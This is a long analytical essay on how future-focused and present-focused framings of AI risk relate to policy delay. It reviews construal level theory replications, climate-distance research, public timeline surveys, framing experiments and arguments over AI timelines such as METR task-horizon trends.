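# Future-focused and present-focused framings of AI risk, and how a sense of distance delays policy

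## The two framings and the claim that distance causes delay

A framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress when describing it. The future-focused framing of artificial intelligence (AI) risk, which critics call speculative, stresses dangers from systems more capable than today's, up to machines that escape human control and threaten human survival. The present-focused framing stresses harms that AI already causes, such as fraud, biased decisions, lost jobs or harm to children. Many people use both framings.

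The argument that framing matters to policy is that a danger from machines that do not exist yet sounds remote, and lawmakers put off remote problems. They will therefore wait even if the machines are only a few years away, as they may well be. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that estimates of how long AI will take to match the most competent humans at most mental work have fallen quickly in recent years, and that many people now expect it within a decade. Whether a sense of remoteness really delays laws is a harder question, which became pressing because of a public dispute that began in 2023.

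### How the split became public

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The letter has since gathered 31,810 signatures.

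Critics treated the 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" as a warning about imaginary future machines, which is only partly fair. The letter did ask whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, but it also asked about propaganda and about automating jobs away. It presented the danger as near, stating that AI systems were already becoming competitive with humans at general tasks and that the time for outside review of new training runs had come.

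The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) published a response on 31 March. It came from the researchers behind "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models that the pause letter cites as evidence. Their response is a clear example of the present-focused framing. They argued that the "hypothetical risks" of powerful digital minds drew attention from what companies were already doing: exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, filling the world with synthetic media, and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted laws that force companies to disclose their training data and model designs. They supported some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks for synthetic media, and agreed with the letter that it was time to act.

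The plainest example of the future-focused framing came two months later, on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released its *Statement on AI Risk*. The one-sentence statement held that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though no leader of Meta did. The statement gives no date for the danger, no account of how it would come about and no policy.

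The organisers anticipated the objection. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they wrote that the harms people already feel need attention too. Their director, Dan Hendrycks, said it was "not too early" to put guardrails in place, since the public had not been paying attention to pandemics before COVID-19 either.

In June, *Nature*'s editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* went beyond the distraction claim, the idea that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. It argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. It argued that this portrayal also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. If the editorial was right, the future-focused framing delays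 rules mainly by making AI sound powerful, rather than by making its risks feel remote. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that some critics wanted to push the question of existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's control over its future) aside, "or into the distant future". On their account, the distance comes at least partly from the people responding to the warning.

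AI safety and AI ethics researchers still work largely apart. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the two fields as silos, with safety treating AI as a problem of control and ethics treating it as a problem of justice. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the vocabulary of their papers. Present effects on working conditions and the environment feature much more in the ethics papers. Mechanistic interpretability (examining a model's internal workings) and monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers appear almost only in the safety papers. The comparison also found risks and remedies that both groups study.

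### Why the usual labels mislead

Writers often call the two sets of concerns "near-term" and "long-term". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, object to both terms. Bias, inequality and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future, so "near-term" is inaccurate, and it can make the people who work on them sound short-sighted. "Long-term" may also be inaccurate, because failures to control AI could do serious harm within a decade and may already be doing so. It also flatters those who apply it to themselves. "Ethics" and "safety" are hardly better, because what we owe future people is an ethical question, and biased policing software is a safety problem for the people it harms.

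Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, had already shown that researchers used the two terms for several different things: how advanced the AI is, how soon it affects society, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. A concern can be near-term in one of these respects and long-term in another. For example, injustice that spreads through today's simple algorithms might entrench inequality for generations. This concern involves current technology but long-run effects, so it fits neither category.

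People don't divide neatly into two groups, either. Bristow and colleagues list security professionals, open-source developers, start-up investors and people in poorer countries among those who fit neither stereotype. They find that the two stereotyped camps have much in common, including support for many of the same policies and a belief that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously. They suggest that one root difference is how likely each camp thinks AI is to escape control. "Near" and "long" are poor descriptions of that disagreement, since it is about probability. The camps also differ in values, whatever odds they give. One prioritizes the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the other prioritizes those who carry the heaviest burdens in society.

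### What "speculative" can mean

A critic who calls a risk speculative may mean that it is far off, that it is improbable, or that nobody has direct evidence for it. One of these can be true without the others. The repayment of a thirty-year government bond is distant, but it is close to certain and fully documented. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of striking Earth in 2032. An impact was improbable, but the estimate was based on measurements, and further measurements all but ruled out an impact.

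COVID-19 in early March 2020 shows the opposite combination. The virus was spreading fast, and simple extrapolation suggested that a pandemic would soon follow. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* recounts that people still insisted there was "no evidence" it would cause one, because the forecast required assumptions.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, brought up the virus in a dispute over the word "speculative". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had defined a risk as speculative if nobody yet knows whether its true probability is zero and further research could settle that. The asteroid qualified. Nuclear war does not, because its uncertainty comes from how events will unfold, and more observation is unlikely to remove it. AI that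 catastrophically pursues the wrong goals qualifies, because the argument for that risk rests on assumptions that may or may not hold for the systems people actually build. The definition does not depend on time, so a speculative risk could be due next year.

The AI Futures Project rejected this distinction. It replied that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the prediction site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%. Someone with perfect foresight would put either catastrophe at 0% or 100%. The harms that Narayanan and Kapoor rank higher, such as the erosion of social trust, also lack a precise model. This seems right as an objection to a sharp boundary, but it does not make all risks equally well grounded, and the group concedes that the AI case is harder to estimate than the nuclear one. What matters for policy is the group's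 further point that great uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if one were certain of safety.

Earlier exchanges confused these meanings. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used survey data to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. He took this to answer the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that such AI could threaten humanity's existence. Prunkl and Whittlestone recall the reply by Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, two researchers who share Bostrom's concern, that Bostrom's argument never assumed superhuman AI was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone also quote the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who said he did not worry about advanced AI for the same reason he did not worry about "overpopulation on Mars". His stated reason was that nobody had set foot on the planet, so nobody could worry about it productively. Ng was doubting that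 early work would be of any use, and that doubt could apply to a danger at any distance, even though his remark sounds like one about dates.

There is some evidence on which of these disagreements matters most. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show, and human coders checked a sample covering thirty speakers. They found 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk, and compared the reasoning behind opposing conclusions pair by pair. The disagreements came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, and much less from values.

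Koçak and colleagues compare Yann LeCun, an optimist about AI, with the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree on what AI can do at present. They differ on how fast capabilities will arrive, but also on whether people could recover from a failure, which is not a question of time. LeCun expects personal AI assistants to filter out manipulation by hostile AI, much as spam filters block junk mail. That argument would mostly hold even if the capabilities arrived twenty years earlier. The study looked at podcast guests rather than legislators, and the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that move them. Still, the comparison suggests that not everyone who dismisses a future danger does so because it seems far away.

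### The claim, link by link

With the meanings apart, one can state the claim about delay as a chain of four links:

1. Warnings about systems more capable than today's make the risk feel distant.
2. Because the risk feels distant, voters and officials care less about it.
3. Because they care less, officials wait or ask for more proof.
4. Because officials wait, rules arrive after the systems they should have covered.

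The claim needs every link. Laws could come too late, and future-focused warnings could sound remote, without one causing the other.

"Distant" here refers to what psychologists call psychological distance, which is how far removed something feels from oneself in time, place, social connection or likelihood. A danger can therefore feel distant simply because it seems unreal. Two findings would count against the claim that warnings about future catastrophe make AI risk feel distant. One is that people who hear these warnings judge catastrophe both likely and soon, and the other is that present-focused warnings leave people feeling just as remote from the problem. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. This is evidence against the view that the public finds the idea absurd, but it doesn't show whether people expect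 the threat in ten years or two hundred.

The claim that distance causes indifference would fail if people who expect powerful AI within a few years ranked it no higher among the country's problems than people who expect it in fifty years. Fraud and biased decisions are present harms, so if voters give those low priority too, something other than distance must explain it.

Officials who think powerful AI is both close and important but still decline to regulate it would count against the idea that indifference explains why officials hold back, and they are not hard to imagine. In 2024 a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most competent humans. Rendall and colleagues cite this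 alongside the Trump administration's promise to dismantle "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning a race with China. People who think this way hardly need persuading that AI matters. If they are hurrying because they expect powerful AI, making it feel closer could speed up development without changing the rules.

Polarisation is another rival explanation for the delay. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and takes the dangers seriously, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that some of the least sensible voices rose to the top in 2023 and 2024. He says they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. In his account, a backlash followed and the issue became polarised and gridlocked, even though he thinks real danger was considerably closer in 2026 than in 2023. On this explanation, talk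 about the future still delays policy, but by dividing people rather than by making the danger seem distant. An advocate who blames distance will stress how soon the danger may come, but if polarisation is the cause, more alarm could make it worse.

Requests for more proof are ambiguous in the same way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on how the state should govern the most capable AI models, quotes international experts on the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may have little scientific evidence, while those who wait may find it is too late to prevent harm. Officials face this choice equally whether they think the danger is two years away or thirty. It would be a better sign that the danger feels distant if officials demanded stronger proof for future dangers than for present harms of similar severity and uncertainty. If they demand the same proof for both,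 distance does not explain the request.

The argument also assumes that waiting makes policy late. That would be false if officials waited but advanced AI took even longer to arrive, so the argument depends on estimates of when it will arrive. It would also be weaker if lawmakers who started early did no better than those who waited. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a policy Delphi, a survey of experts over several rounds, on the future of European AI governance. Most of the panel expected AI to outrun governments' capacity to regulate it within ten years. One expert pointed out that the European Union's AI Act took several years to draft and that many people still thought it rushed and premature. Another said that its original risk categories could not handle general-purpose models well, and the drafters dealt with those models separately in the final text. Some of the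 lateness therefore comes from lead time, the gap between starting work on a rule and the rule taking effect, and from the difficulty of writing rules for a technology that changes during the drafting. Waiting can still do harm, because the market may by then have settled into an unsafe pattern that is harder to undo. But to blame a late rule on distance, one would have to show that officials started late because the danger seemed remote.

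## Whether advanced AI feels far away, and whether making it feel near changes minds

People who blame distance for slow AI policy usually rely on construal level theory, whether or not they know it. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed it to explain how thinking about next year differs from thinking about tomorrow. The theory might explain why warnings about future AI fail to concern voters, and it seems to imply that making the danger feel closer would help. Psychologists have tested both ideas, mostly on subjects other than AI, and found much weaker support than the theory's popularity would suggest.

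### What construal level theory predicts

The theory starts from four kinds of psychological distance: time, place, social connection and likelihood, the last of which psychologists call hypothetical distance. A voter could easily see an AI catastrophe as distant in all four ways, as a problem for engineers in a California laboratory, decades from now, that will probably never happen.

According to the theory, people think more abstractly about things that feel more distant. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love, but by the day before, the guest is thinking about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

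This shift in thinking is then supposed to affect judgement and behaviour. Campaigners tend to assume that an abstract danger feels less urgent, so people do less about it. On this view, people who hear "loss of human control" think only of a general idea, while people who hear a warning about fraud picture a relative's cloned voice on the phone asking for money.

Thinking about a risk abstractly may not make it feel less urgent. *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* argues that, under the theory, reducing distance should change how people decide but should not in itself make them more willing to act. In the paper's two experiments, participants who focused on climate change as something distant relied more on their scepticism when they judged the risk, and those who focused on it as something near relied more on their fear. Making the danger feel closer would then do little for someone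 who isn't afraid of it. The theory could even imply that distance increases support, since it holds that people judge distant plans mainly by how desirable they are and near ones by how feasible they are. A treaty to limit superintelligence might therefore be most popular while it is still remote, before anyone has to think about inspectors and costs.

### How the theory has held up

Researchers often measure how abstractly people think with the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire that lists everyday actions and offers two descriptions of each. Locking a door, for instance, is either "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". The score is the number of times a person picks the more abstract description.

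In a 1998 experiment, Liberman and Trope asked people to imagine doing activities either tomorrow or next year. The next-year group gave more abstract answers, with a difference of 0.92 standard deviations between the group averages. At that size, the average person in the next-year group would give more abstract answers than about 82% of the tomorrow group. That is a very large effect for social psychology, but the experiment had only 32 participants.

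Calderon and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,941 people, as part of a project with 11,775 participants in 27 countries and regions. On average, the next-year group chose 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19 and the tomorrow group chose 9.09. The standard deviation was about 4, so the effect was 0.08 standard deviations, which means the average person in the next-year group would score higher than about 53% of the tomorrow group. A study would need roughly 4,900 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. The effect was 0.04 for distance in space and 0.03 for likelihood, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Social distance had an effect of 0.27 in the opposite direction to the one predicted, but this disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the abstract descriptions also sounding nicer.

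The participants rated next year as feeling much farther off than tomorrow, and a 5% chance as much farther off than a 95% chance, but they didn't think much more abstractly as a result.

Defenders of the theory replied in the commentary *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, blaming inattentive participants, people answering in a second language, translations that lost the original meaning, and confusing instructions. They also report a reanalysis and a new study that both find an effect of time. The complaint about translations is harder to dismiss than the one about attention, since Calderon and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the people who had failed a comprehension check and still got 0.08.

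Independent evidence also supports a modest effect of time. *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* (Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood) tested 485 Californian students in a laboratory, using an analysis plan fixed in advance, and found an effect of 0.28. The effect is therefore probably real, but perhaps a third of its original size under good conditions. The evidence from the wider literature looks weaker. The *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with two and a half times as many participants, and 19 failed to replicate.

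Likelihood matters most for AI, because critics call the warnings "speculative", but it has about the weakest support of the four kinds of psychological distance. In *Subjective Likelihood and the Construal Level of Future Events*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) tried and failed to reproduce the finding that people think about unlikely events more abstractly.

Distance may still delay AI policy. The replications tested whether distance makes people think more abstractly, but people can neglect a remote danger for other reasons. For example, a 5% chance of harm deserves less worry than a 95% chance of the same harm, and a disaster in 2060 will fall largely on other people. The failed replications remove the best-known explanation of why distance would matter, but climate researchers have tried to find out directly whether it does.

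### The lesson from climate change

*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) found little evidence that people ignore climate change because they picture it happening later and somewhere else, as campaigners have long assumed. The psychologist Ben Newell gives the numbers in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023). In 27 opinion polls from around the world, most people said climate change was happening now and nearby. Almost half of Americans already thought in 1997 that it had begun. The review also covered 30 studies and found very little sign that making climate change feel closer led people to do more about it. For example, participants who watched videos of local damage had much the same intentions as those who watched videos of damage far away.

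In some of the studies, people who thought of climate change as a problem for far-off places were more willing to support action, perhaps out of concern for poorer countries.

A newer analysis, *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?* (2026), gives somewhat more support to the idea that distance matters. It pools 40 studies with 36,305 participants and finds that people who feel more distant from climate change act less. The correlation is −0.24, so felt distance statistically accounts for about 6% of the variation in action. This doesn't show which causes which. People who already care about the climate read more about it and may feel closer to it for that reason, and political loyalties could easily drive both felt distance and action.

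Experiments can separate cause from effect. In the largest one, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Reducing psychological distance strengthened belief in climate change more than any other intervention, but only by 2.3%. A different exercise increased policy support the most, and none of the eleven increased effortful action. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* interprets these results as vindicating the idea that distance matters, because the exercise that most increased policy support worked by connecting people with later generations, and so reduced social distance. That is a fair point about which message ranked first, but it doesn't make the effects any larger, and if nearly any successful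 message counts as reducing some kind of distance, the idea predicts little.

Even the feeling of distance is hard to change deliberately. *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?* reports experiments designed to make climate change feel closer, both in time and socially, which had inconsistent effects on how distant it felt to participants.

Newell suggests that campaigns would do better to persuade people that they can act and that acting will work. He also warns that constant talk of psychological distance may discourage people by leading them to overestimate how remote the problem seems to others. Both points apply to AI. For example, a voter who thinks that powerful AI is near but that no law could slow it has no reason to ask for a law.

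The comparison with climate has limits, so it would be rash to apply the numbers from climate research to AI. People can see fires and floods, but nobody has seen an AI escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Much of the climate research also concerns private behaviour, such as driving less, whereas what matters for AI is mostly whether people support rules for companies. Still, the climate research gives a reason to check whether the public thinks AI is far away before trying to persuade them that it is near.

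### When the public expects advanced AI

Americans do not seem to think advanced AI is far away. The Sentience Institute, a non-profit research organisation, runs a nationally representative survey called AIMS (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience). Its summary of the 2023 results, *Public opinion on AI safety*, gives median estimates of two years until AI has "general intelligence" and five years until both human-level AI and superintelligence. Taken literally, these estimates mean that half the country expected machines more intelligent than people by about 2028.

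GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a January 2019 report, found that the American public expected such machines sooner than AI researchers did, so this is not just an effect of ChatGPT. Differences in how the surveys defined the technology seemed too small to explain the gap.

The exact years are only a rough guide. In the AIMS survey, 20% of respondents thought that some AI systems were already sentient, and 10% thought ChatGPT was. Someone who believes that will naturally give an early date for general intelligence, without expecting anything dramatic to follow. Answers also depend on how the question is worded, and some other polls have put artificial general intelligence more than twenty years away. Still, it is hard to conclude from these answers that the public thinks advanced AI is generations away.

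People are not especially calm about AI. If they were, while also expecting it soon, that would fit the theory badly. In the AIMS survey, 63% supported banning AI that is smarter than humans, and only 23% trusted AI companies to put safety before profit. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* describes a more recent poll, in which 55% of families with incomes of $50,000 or less were somewhat or very worried about AI replacing their jobs. Such polls don't measure how much weight people put on these opinions, since a person can support a ban in a survey without ever thinking about AI when voting.

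If there is a gap between what people expect from AI and how much they care, hypothetical distance (how unlikely the danger seems) is a more likely explanation than distance in time. A person can expect superintelligence in five years and still find the idea that it might kill everyone absurd. Hearing that it will arrive even sooner won't change that person's mind, because they doubt the danger rather than the date. The AIMS figures don't show how many people think this way, but they do suggest that an advocate who stresses short timelines may be arguing for something much of the audience already believes.

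### Changing the date: Menon and Zhang

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), an experiment on job loss by political scientists Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University, comes closest to a direct test with AI. Zhang had reason to expect little effect, because in three earlier experiments, reported in *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it.

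In March 2024, Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups read that experts predicted AI would be able to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The predicted year was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The control group read no forecast. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, said how worried they were, and rated several policies, including a universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining.

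A nearer date did not generally make people more worried about losing jobs or more favourable to any of those three policies. When the researchers combined the three forecast groups and compared them with the control group, reading that AI threatens jobs had raised concern about unemployment a little but had not changed policy preferences.

UC Merced's own account, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), is inconsistent about worry. It says in one place that shorter timelines made respondents slightly more anxious, and in another that only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly. The paper's abstract supports the second version better, since it reports no general increase from shorter timelines. If only the most distant forecast raised worry significantly, that is nearly the reverse of what the claim about distance predicts. However, a significant result for 2060 and an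 insignificant one for 2026 do not prove that 2060 worried people more than 2026 did. The two effects may have been almost the same size, on either side of the significance threshold.

Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable. A reader in March 2024 who learned that AI would threaten teachers and nurses by 2026 had to imagine this happening in less than three years, and could see little sign of it in schools or hospitals. If this explanation is right, giving a danger an earlier date can make it seem less likely, and an advocate who announces the earliest defensible date may lose as much in credibility as he gains in urgency. This is only a conjecture, since the experiment did not test how credible people found the forecasts.

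The study also doesn't rule out small effects. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a comparison between two groups that size will often miss a difference of less than about 0.16 standard deviations. In addition, the study was about jobs. Most adults can easily picture losing a job, and retraining and basic income are long-debated policies on which many people have settled views. The experiment doesn't show whether a nearer date would have more effect for a danger that people find hard to picture, such as losing control of AI.

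### Changing the story: the As-If Machine

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to make an event feel close by using much more detail than a date provides. Participants use AI to write a story about their own lives after something has gone wrong. They first answer questions about their circumstances. A language model uses the answers to write an opening, predicts how the event would affect that person, and turns the prediction into a plot. Participants then continue the story, and whenever they pause, the program suggests a few more words, which they can accept or ignore.

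The first experiment was about science funding and had 1,007 participants. One group used the As-If Machine to write for about six minutes about waiting 14 months for a specialist appointment because the government had cut grants for medical training. A second group read a story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy, a text that earlier researchers had used to build support for science. A third group used the same writing tool on an irrelevant topic, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. The second experiment, with 894 participants, had the same design but was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupts everyday life, and its comparison text was a scenario from a NATO workshop.

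The researchers measured psychological closeness by asking, for example, how clearly people could imagine the effects on themselves. They also measured support for the relevant policies. The table gives the differences between groups in standard deviations. The bottom row is the middle row minus the top row.

| Comparison | Science funding: closeness | Science funding: support | Satellites: closeness | Satellites: support |
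|---|---|---|---|---|
| As-If Machine against the expert text | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| As-If Machine against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Expert text against unrelated writing | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

The tool made both problems feel closer by almost exactly the same amount. Support rose substantially for satellite security but hardly at all for science funding. So making a problem feel much closer can leave opinion almost unchanged.

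Ashkinaze and colleagues think the reason is that people had already made up their minds about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the preceding two years, and ideology predicted people's views on it much better. Within the science experiment, the tool did increase support among people who said they knew little about the subject, by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert text, but it had practically no effect on the rest. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not vary how settled people's opinions were, and the two experiments measured support differently. The science experiment used only two questions, one of which hardly concerned policy, since it asked how much American science had benefited the respondent over the past ten years. The satellite experiment used seven finer scales about importance, spending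 and voting.

The satellite results don't establish that closeness caused the support, although closeness carries most of the indirect effect on attitudes in the paper's statistical model. Nobody assigned closeness at random. Participants reported it at the same sitting as their opinions, and something else about the writing could have raised both. The bottom row of the table gives another reason for doubt. In the satellite experiment, reading the expert text raised closeness by about 0.52 and support by only 0.13. Using the As-If Machine instead of reading the text added less closeness (0.38) but much more support (0.54). These estimates are rough, each with a margin of error of around 0.15, but if closeness alone produced the support, one would expect the bigger increase in closeness to bring the bigger increase in support. Writing the story yourself may commit you to it, or participants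 may have discovered something new, since many said they had never realised how much they relied on satellites to pay for things.

Some participants in the science experiment complained that they could not believe in the 14-month wait, and one person in the satellite experiment found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Concrete detail helps people picture a danger, but it also gives them something specific to reject. Other participants became absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of the policy. Someone who spends six minutes writing vividly about being replaced by AI may end up planning to retrain rather than wanting a law.

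### From closeness to support

Menon and Zhang present their result as further evidence that making people feel closer to a risk does not necessarily increase support for policies against it. But their experiment may be a weak test of that claim. By the university's account, participants who read the forecasts did not meaningfully change their views on when jobs would disappear. If the forecasts didn't make the danger feel closer, the unchanged policy views are evidence about the message more than about the effect of closeness. The As-If Machine experiments don't have this problem, because participants clearly did feel closer to the risk, and their support for policy increased in some cases but not in others.

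Together, the two studies suggest that a personal story is a good way to make a danger feel close, while announcing an earlier date does so poorly. They also suggest that making a danger feel close has the most effect when people have not yet formed a view on the subject. Neither finding supports the simple version of the claim, that the public neglects AI because it seems far off and would demand action if it seemed near.

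Neither study was about AI catastrophe, so applying their results to it is a guess. It resembles satellite security in that few people have a worked-out opinion on questions such as whether companies should have to test models for the ability to escape control. But it also resembles science funding, because AI is constantly in the news and people bring strong feelings about it to any question. If opinions are hardening, as Amodei's account of polarisation implies, stories that make the danger feel closer will work less well each year. Believability should also be a bigger problem for extinction than for a satellite failure, since far more people doubt that extinction could happen.

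These experiments also do not fully test the claim about delay. Participants gave their opinions within minutes of reading or writing, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted a week. They rated policies that a researcher presented to them, but a legislator deciding what to work on cares less about whether voters approve of a rule when asked than about whether they will remember it when they vote. The satellite experiment came closest to measuring that. Its participants were asked how important the issue was for the country compared with others, and about voting against a candidate who cut its funding. The As-If Machine raised scores for both importance and action. But participants answered with the subject fresh in their minds, unlike most people at an election.

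## How near advanced AI is: the arguments for short and long timelines

In 2023 half of Americans expected superintelligence within about five years. Specialists disagree about the timing. Some full-time forecasters think AI companies will no longer need human researchers in 2027, while others expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. A timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and the two views conflict less than they seem to because people who give different dates often have different levels in mind.

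### Four milestones

Human-level performance on a task means AI does it as well as a skilled person, usually as measured by a test. Automated AI research means a company no longer needs people to develop its next model. Wide economic use means ordinary firms and public services rely on AI for much of their work. Catastrophic capability means a system could cause harm on a huge scale, for example by escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon.

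AI could reach some of these milestones long before others. It could do most of the research in one laboratory while hospitals and law firms worked much as before, and such a system could be dangerous even with few customers.

One famous forecast failed because it treated a task as a whole job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that within five years computers would read scans so well that the profession of radiologist would disappear, but it still exists. In a 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026), Hinton called his prediction "way early" and gave two reasons. Hospitals did more scans when AI made them cheaper to read, and he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only interpreted scans and never talked to anyone. His prediction was much closer on the task of reading scans, for which, by his count, American regulators have approved about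 a hundred AI systems.

The term "artificial general intelligence" adds to the confusion because it has no agreed definition. Henry Papadatos, who runs the French non-profit SaferAI, says in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) that the term made sense when AI could only play chess or Go but means less now that systems are already fairly general.

The AI Futures Project avoids the phrase by defining its milestones through choices a company would make. An "automated coder" exists when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Neither definition covers the rest of the economy.

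### The trend in task length

The best-known argument for short timelines has three premises. The first is that the length of the tasks AI can complete has been doubling every few months. The second is that this doubling will continue for a few more years. The third is that an AI that can complete long enough tasks, perhaps those that take a person a year, could do most AI research itself.

The first premise comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organization pays professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs AI models on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how each model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. This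 length measures how hard a task is for people, based on how long they take to do it. AI usually finishes several times faster.

According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the model behind the original ChatGPT managed tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, GPT-4 managed four minutes in March 2023, GPT-5 had reached three hours by August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours in February 2026. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. *METR Time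 Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, had predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November 2026.

A rough calculation shows how much the forecast depends on the second premise. At the stricter standard of 80% success, the best model in spring 2026 had a horizon of about four hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is nine doublings away. If the horizon doubles every four months, AI would reach a one-year horizon in spring 2029. If it doubles every seven months, as METR earlier estimated, that would take until the middle of 2031. The third premise affects the date less, because requiring three years of work instead of one adds only about six months at the faster pace.

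But the third premise may not become true at any length. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use the trend in their own forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but concede that they don't know what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They also report strong disagreement about whether the doublings will speed up, which can change the predicted date a great deal.

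Other critics doubt the measurements. METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving little to set an upper limit on its ability. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer scores every task, that no task involves dealing with other agents, and that mistakes rarely have consequences. He also thinks the people who set the human times were too few and too similar to METR's own staff.

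METR agrees with much of this. It compares its task times to those of a new employee or freelancer who has never seen the project, and says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job. These objections are good reasons to distrust the claim that AI "can do a week of work", but weaker reasons to doubt the trend. If real work is always ten times harder than METR's tasks, AI reaches any given level on real work about a year later.

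### AI's share of AI research

A separate argument for short timelines is that if AI speeds up AI research, better models will arrive sooner and speed it up further. This assumes that AI already contributes substantially to the research, that its contribution is growing, and that nothing else, such as a shortage of chips, will hold research back.

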